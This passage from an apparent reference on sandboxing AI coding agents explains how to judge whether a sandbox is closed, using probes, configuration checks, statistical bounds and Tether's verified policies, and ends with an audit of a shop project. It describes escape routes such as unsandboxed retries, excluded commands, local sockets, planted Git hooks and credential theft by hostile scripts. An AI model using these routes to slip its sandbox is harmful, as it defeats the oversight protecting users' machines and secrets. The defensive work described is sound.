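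Unlike a fixed rule, a judge can take the purpose of an action into account. The shop project's rules let a post-install script upload source code to registry.npmjs.org, because `npm install` needs that host. AgentBouncer's model would detect that an installation was trying to upload the project and could block it. A fixed rule that allows only downloads would also stop the upload, but someone has to foresee the problem and write such a rule for each host.

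A judge's mistake can expose more if the judge can widen access than if it can only narrow it. By default, AgentBouncer's model can approve anything outside the fixed profile, so a mistake can expose any file that the agent's account can open. If the judge works within a fixed default-deny policy, a mistake can expose only what that policy already permits. Sandlock's callback works this way, tightening rules that the developer has already set. ClawGuard and AgentBouncer both support fixed denials that the model cannot override, although AgentBouncer's default profile contains none.

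For the shop project, the safest combination is to keep the existing file and network rules and add a judge that blocks suspicious actions those rules would allow. The developer would still have to add a host by hand when a package needed one, and the second check on uploads and edits would cause some delay. For a routine job that always needs the same few files and hosts, the fixed rules are probably enough.

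## Tests and proofs: judging whether a sandbox is closed

In this reference, a sandbox is closed relative to a stated policy, set of processes and threat if no process in the set can do anything the policy is meant to prevent, even when an attacker with the stated abilities tries to make it do so. Unless all three are stated, nobody can check the claim that a sandbox "is closed". For the shop project, a developer could check this claim: "No shell command that Claude Code starts can read `~/.aws/credentials`, even if the command comes from a hostile package, provided the package's author cannot exploit an unknown kernel flaw."

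### Three questions

Let H be the harmful acts that the developer wants to prevent, F the acts that the written policy forbids, and R the acts that the agent's processes can complete in practice. The sandbox is closed if H and R have no act in common. This is guaranteed if F contains everything in H and nothing in F is also in R. Each way of failing breaks one of these conditions, which gives three questions to ask:

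1. Does the written policy forbid the harm? If not, there is a rule gap.
2. Does the software apply the policy to the processes it governs? If not, there is an enforcement fault.
3. Does every process and channel that the agent can use fall under the policy? If not, there is a coverage gap.

A developer answers the first question by reading the policy, the second mostly by testing, and the third by listing everything the agent can start or contact. Tests can't make up for a bad answer to the first. The shop project's rules let a script upload source code to registry.npmjs.org, so the sandbox is open to that harm even if the software applies the rules perfectly.

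### Three kinds of probe

Boundary-Bench, the tool that measured how much strict policies reduce agents' success, checks each sandbox before the agent starts. Davidovich and colleagues use three kinds of small test, which they call probes:

- A direct probe attempts something the policy forbids, such as writing to a system directory. It must fail.
- An adversarial probe attempts something forbidden by an indirect route, such as a shell inside another shell, a child process, a server's bare IP address or an unusual port. It must fail too.
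- An enablement probe attempts something the policy permits. It must succeed.

Indirect routes need their own tests because a rule may cover only the direct route. *Locking Down Science Gateways with Landlock and Seccomp* (2025) describes tests of a sandbox for scientific software on shared computers. The testers opened a shell from inside a text editor, and the shell had the same limits as the editor. They also put a copy of `sudo`, which runs commands as the administrator, in a permitted directory, and Landlock still blocked it. Landlock does not restrict UDP traffic, so they used seccomp to block it. Tests that tried only TCP connections would have missed that gap.

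Enablement probes are needed because a forbidden act can fail for reasons other than the sandbox's rules. If the machine's network is down, every forbidden connection fails, and a sandbox with no network rules passes the other two kinds of probe. The error message helps identify the cause. Under Boundary-Bench's strictest policy, a forbidden host produces an HTTP 403 error from the proxy, and a forbidden write produces a "read-only file system" error. "No such file" is ambiguous, since bubblewrap may have hidden the file or the file may never have existed. The tester should confirm that the file opens outside the sandbox.

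If a required probe fails, Boundary-Bench discards the attempt and starts again with a fresh sandbox. A warning alone would let the agent start work with the forbidden route open, and in an unattended run nobody might read the warning in time. A probe that stopped the run if it could reach an outside host would probably have prevented the attacks on real organisations in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. Probes at start-up do not detect later changes, such as the user approving a new host an hour into the session.

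Anthropic gives Claude Code users a manual check. The user asks Claude to run a few test commands, one of which tries to create the file `~/sandbox-probe`. If that succeeds even though commands aren't allowed to write to the home directory, the user should open the `/sandbox` panel to see whether the sandbox is on and its dependencies are installed. Claude has to run the commands because commands typed at Claude Code's `!` prompt usually run outside the sandbox. The user should also decline any offer to retry a failed command without the sandbox, because the retry will succeed and make a working sandbox look broken.

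### What to inspect besides probes

A probe suite covers a limited number of acts on one machine. Several weaknesses are easier to find by inspecting the configuration.

Claude Code combines path lists from several settings files, so no single file contains the whole policy. The Config tab of the `/sandbox` panel shows the merged policy, including most of the protected paths. The tab shows only the current policy, so it is of limited use after an incident. *Airlock* (2026) describes a research sandbox that logs every file decision and every policy it loads or removes. Each policy record includes the policy's origin and its hash, a short fingerprint of the contents, so an investigator can tell which rules applied to each decision.

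Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed if a required package is missing, unless the user has set `failIfUnavailable`. OpenShell's default `best_effort` setting can also weaken protection without stopping. With this setting, OpenShell uses the newest version of Landlock that the host's kernel supports, even if that version is old, according to NVIDIA's *Support Matrix*. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema* recommends the setting for most deployments because container images contain different paths, and says that OpenShell logs a warning for each path it skips. Someone judging an OpenShell sandbox should read that log or switch to `hard_requirement`.

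Wang and Zheng chose the stricter behaviour for Sandlock, which checks the Landlock version at start-up and refuses to run on anything below 6. Sandlock needs the file rules that Landlock introduced in version 1, the TCP port rules from version 4, and the limits on signals and some local sockets from version 6. The check ensures that a policy tested on a new kernel cannot become weaker on an old one without warning.

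**Excluded commands.** Claude Code compares each `excludedCommands` entry with the text of the whole command line, and every command in the line has to match. An entry for `docker compose *` therefore leaves `npm ci && docker compose build` in the sandbox. A reviewer should check which files each excluded program reads and whether the agent can write to them. Docker Compose, for example, reads its instructions from a file in the project.

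If a command fails in the sandbox and no allow rule covers it, the permission mode determines whether Claude Code retries it outside the sandbox. Claude Code asks the user in Manual mode, uses a classifier to decide in auto mode, refuses in `dontAsk` mode and retries without asking in `bypassPermissions` mode. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` stops these retries, but commands can still run outside the sandbox if they are on the excluded list or if the sandbox fails to start.

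**Processes and tools outside the sandbox.** Claude Code runs its file and web tools, hooks, local MCP servers, language servers and status line command outside the sandbox. When Claude controls the screen, it works on the user's real desktop. Subagents, which the main agent starts to handle part of a task, use the same sandbox settings as the main session. To put all these processes inside one boundary, Anthropic recommends running Claude Code itself in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime.

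**Local sockets.** On Linux, Claude Code needs an optional seccomp filter to block Unix domain sockets. Without it, a command that a network namespace has cut off from the internet can still talk to services on the same machine. WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows, uses such a socket to start Windows programs. Without the filter, a sandboxed command may be able to start a program on the Windows host, where the Linux file and network rules don't apply. Cloud machines can have similar channels. Boundary-Bench blocks its sandbox provider's control ports, through which an agent might gain further access.

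### How NVIDIA's list compares

In *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, NVIDIA's red team treats three controls as mandatory: limiting network egress, blocking writes outside the workspace, and blocking writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever those files are. It also recommends blocking reads outside the workspace, sandboxing hooks and local tool servers, using a virtual machine with its own kernel, supplying secrets only when a task needs them, and regularly rebuilding the sandbox.

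NVIDIA makes OpenShell, so it has a commercial interest in what counts as good practice. But its guidance is stricter than OpenShell's defaults. NVIDIA says users should approve an exception each time it is needed, because an attacker can later use a stored approval, yet OpenShell keeps network approvals until someone destroys the sandbox. NVIDIA also says the operating system must block writes outside the workspace, but OpenShell's `best_effort` setting lets a sandbox start without Landlock.

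Both lists include processes outside the sandbox as a weakness. NVIDIA's also includes the shared kernel. Commands under Seatbelt or bubblewrap use the host's kernel, so a flaw there can expose the whole machine. NVIDIA also warns that a long-lived sandbox accumulates secrets and code from earlier work. It counts `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions for the agent, among the files an attacker could change to influence later sessions. Anthropic's published list of protected paths does not include that file.

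Blocking reads outside the workspace should rank higher for a developer's laptop than it does in NVIDIA's guidance. NVIDIA relies mainly on egress rules to stop leaks, but many allowed hosts accept uploads. It also advises organisations to validate their sandboxes regularly but doesn't explain how. Boundary-Bench's probes are a more concrete starting point.

### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose each trial has the same chance p of a sandbox failure, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

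(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a sandbox passes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, 300 clean trials would occur less than 5% of the time. Even a 1% rate is high for a boundary that an attacker can test repeatedly, since an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

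Sandbox tests often don't meet the bound's assumptions. A file rule usually gives the same answer every time, so running one probe 300 times counts as a single trial. Tests with a rule for `~/.aws` would have missed Claude Code's old trailing-slash fault no matter how many were run, and tests with one allowed domain would have missed the sandbox-runtime fault with empty allowlists.

An adversary is a bigger problem, because the bound applies to the average failure rate over the kinds of trial in the test, whereas an attacker looks for one request that fails and uses it every time. If one in a million spellings of a path gets past a rule, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but someone who reads the code may find it in an afternoon. The 3/n bound therefore doesn't limit an attacker's success, but it is useful for accidents, such as an agent's mistakes on ordinary tasks, provided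 the test tasks resemble the real ones.

The variety of the tests matters more than their number when a sandbox has to withstand an attacker. A good suite tests each rule, each kind of process and each channel, and checks for the flaws described in past advisories. It can also include an opponent that adapts to each refusal, but if it finds no bypass, that shows only that this opponent failed in the time it had.

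### A guarantee about every write

A formal guarantee covers every case that fits its assumptions, including those nobody thought to test. Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, specify one for the sandbox in which they train agents. Let P be a command's process together with all its descendants, and W the task's working directory. The central condition is:

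writes(P) ⊆ W

Su and Wen's specification requires the command and its descendants to write only inside W. It also limits reads to W and a fixed set of system paths, forbids network access, and requires the command to end after a set time. A Landlock ruleset enforces the file conditions, a separate network namespace blocks network access, and a watchdog process enforces the time limit. Su and Wen do not prove that the sandbox meets the specification.

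The guarantee assumes that the kernel supports Landlock and applies it correctly. It can also fail if the launcher leaves a file outside W open for writing. According to *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems* (2024), child processes inherit Landlock's limits, but files that a process opened before entering the sandbox stay unrestricted, so the command may be able to write to the open file.

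The condition covers only writes by P, which further limits the guarantee. If P asks a service outside the sandbox, such as Docker, to write a file outside W, the condition still holds because the service does the writing. The policy also has to put the right files in W. In the shop project, W would include the whole repository, so a command could plant a Git hook without breaking the guarantee. Claude Code's protected paths prevent this.

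### Tether's verified policies

Limits on single acts cannot express every useful rule. A developer may want to let an agent read a confidential file and upload a report, but not upload a report that contains the confidential data. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe a system that keeps track of where data has gone. It handles each command as follows:

1. It runs the command in a temporary layer over the file system, so changes don't reach the real files, and a proxy holds outgoing requests.
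2. It records the command's system calls and translates them into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as reading, copying or uploading a file.
3. It checks each action against the policy and updates the security labels on the files involved.
4. If the policy allows every action, it makes the changes permanent. Otherwise, it discards them.

Suppose `servers.csv` is labeled Sensitive and `report.txt` is labeled Public. Tether lets the agent upload the report. If the agent then copies `servers.csv` over the report, the report becomes Sensitive, and Tether refuses the upload command it allowed before. Passing the data through temporary files doesn't avoid the block, because each copy keeps the label.

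Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy engine in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They proved that adding a permissive rule can't cancel a denial, and that a refused action leaves the security labels unchanged. They also proved seven properties of the policy they tested. One is that secret data never enters the agent's context, the text that the model works from. Part of its proof follows. The labels, from lowest to highest, are Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret, and T is the label of the context.

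1. At the start, T is at most Sensitive. This is an assumption.
2. Only two kinds of action change T: reading a resource and receiving data from the network. Each sets T to the higher of its old value and the source's label.
3. The policy refuses both actions if the source is Secret. After an allowed action, T is therefore the higher of two labels that are each at most Sensitive.
4. By induction, T is at most Sensitive after any number of allowed actions.

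The full property also covers secret data that passes through other files first, which requires more rules. A language model drafts the proofs, but Lean checks every step, so a mistake by the model leads to a rejected proof rather than a false guarantee.

The proofs cover abstract actions, but attacks consist of real system calls. If Tether misses a copy, the label doesn't follow the data and the proof no longer applies to what happened. Sistla and colleagues therefore tested the translation between system calls and abstract actions separately. They generated random chains of file operations, carried out each step by a randomly chosen method, and compared Tether's decision with the correct one. They also had an AI agent attack the system on ten tasks. These tests exposed errors such as overlooked hard links, which are second names for the same file. The attacker's success rate fell from 40%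 to 0% over three versions. If each task counts as one trial, ten trials without a successful attack still leave an upper bound of about 26% on the true success rate.

On recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and stopped 4.7% of harmless runs. Claude Code's auto-mode classifier, with its default rules, blocked 91.6% of the same attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. The comparison favours Tether because it excludes runs that Tether could not fully trace.

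The formula for clean trials gives an upper bound of 0.9% for Tether's miss rate, which is too optimistic. The benchmarks have only 85 distinct attack goals between them, and if attempts at the same goal tend to succeed or fail together, the bound rises to about 3.5%. The researchers also refined the policy on benchmark runs, so the test was not fully independent of the design.

Tether's proven properties depend on the kernel, the system-call tracer, the proxy and the translation into actions all working correctly, and on someone having labelled every sensitive file. It covers only foreground commands, although it can block background processes and databases whose effects it doesn't track. It also can't judge the content of a permitted change, so an agent can put a flaw into source code it is allowed to edit without breaking any of those properties. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 22%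 to 28% of runs on the two benchmarks need that kind of judgement.

### Auditing the shop project

Suppose a developer combines the file, network and credential rules from the earlier sections on a Linux machine, with deny entries for `GITHUB_TOKEN`, `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` and `DATABASE_URL`. The developer also turns on `failIfUnavailable` and turns off unsandboxed retries. The processes to contain are the shell commands that Claude Code starts. The threat is a hostile post-install script whose author has no kernel exploit.

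The probes are best run from the post-install script of a harmless local package, where they have the same rights as a hostile script would. They should use decoys, because if the sandbox failed, a probe that printed the real `~/.aws/credentials` would put the keys into the conversation with the model. For the same reason, a probe for an environment variable should report only whether the variable is set. The developer also runs the file and variable probes in an ordinary terminal, where they should succeed.

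| Claim | Probe | Expected result | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands can't read files in `~/.aws` | Open a decoy there, directly and through a link in the project | Both fail | No service outside the sandbox reads files for the command |
| Commands can't read `.env` | Open it in a copy of the project with dummy passwords | Fails | No other readable file contains the passwords |
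| Commands can't plant a Git hook | Create a file in `.git/hooks` | Fails | The developer reviews other changed scripts before running them |
| Commands can reach only the npm registry | Try another host through the proxy and directly, then the registry on port 22 | All fail | The host name that a program gives the proxy is the true one |
| Commands don't inherit the three secrets | Report whether each variable is set | None is set | No other variable contains a secret |
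| Refused commands stay in the sandbox | Ask Claude to retry a refused write outside it | Fails again | No settings file excludes the command |
| Claude Code won't run without its sandbox | Start it on a spare machine without bubblewrap | Exits | The package, if present, works correctly |
| The task still works | Run `npm install` and the repaired test | Both succeed | The next package needs no other host |

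If all the results are as expected, the developer has good evidence that the sandbox is closed against shell commands that try to steal the listed credentials. It still allows source code to be uploaded to the npm registry.

The sandbox is also not closed for the whole agent, because some of the agent's tools and processes run outside it. A deny rule would stop one of these, the Read tool, from opening `~/.aws/credentials`. Running Claude Code in a virtual machine that holds only the project would contain the others, though the machine would need its own network rules.

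The developer should repeat the audit after each update to Claude Code, since a single release, 2.1.285, changed which settings files can loosen the sandbox. A colleague on a Mac needs a separate audit.
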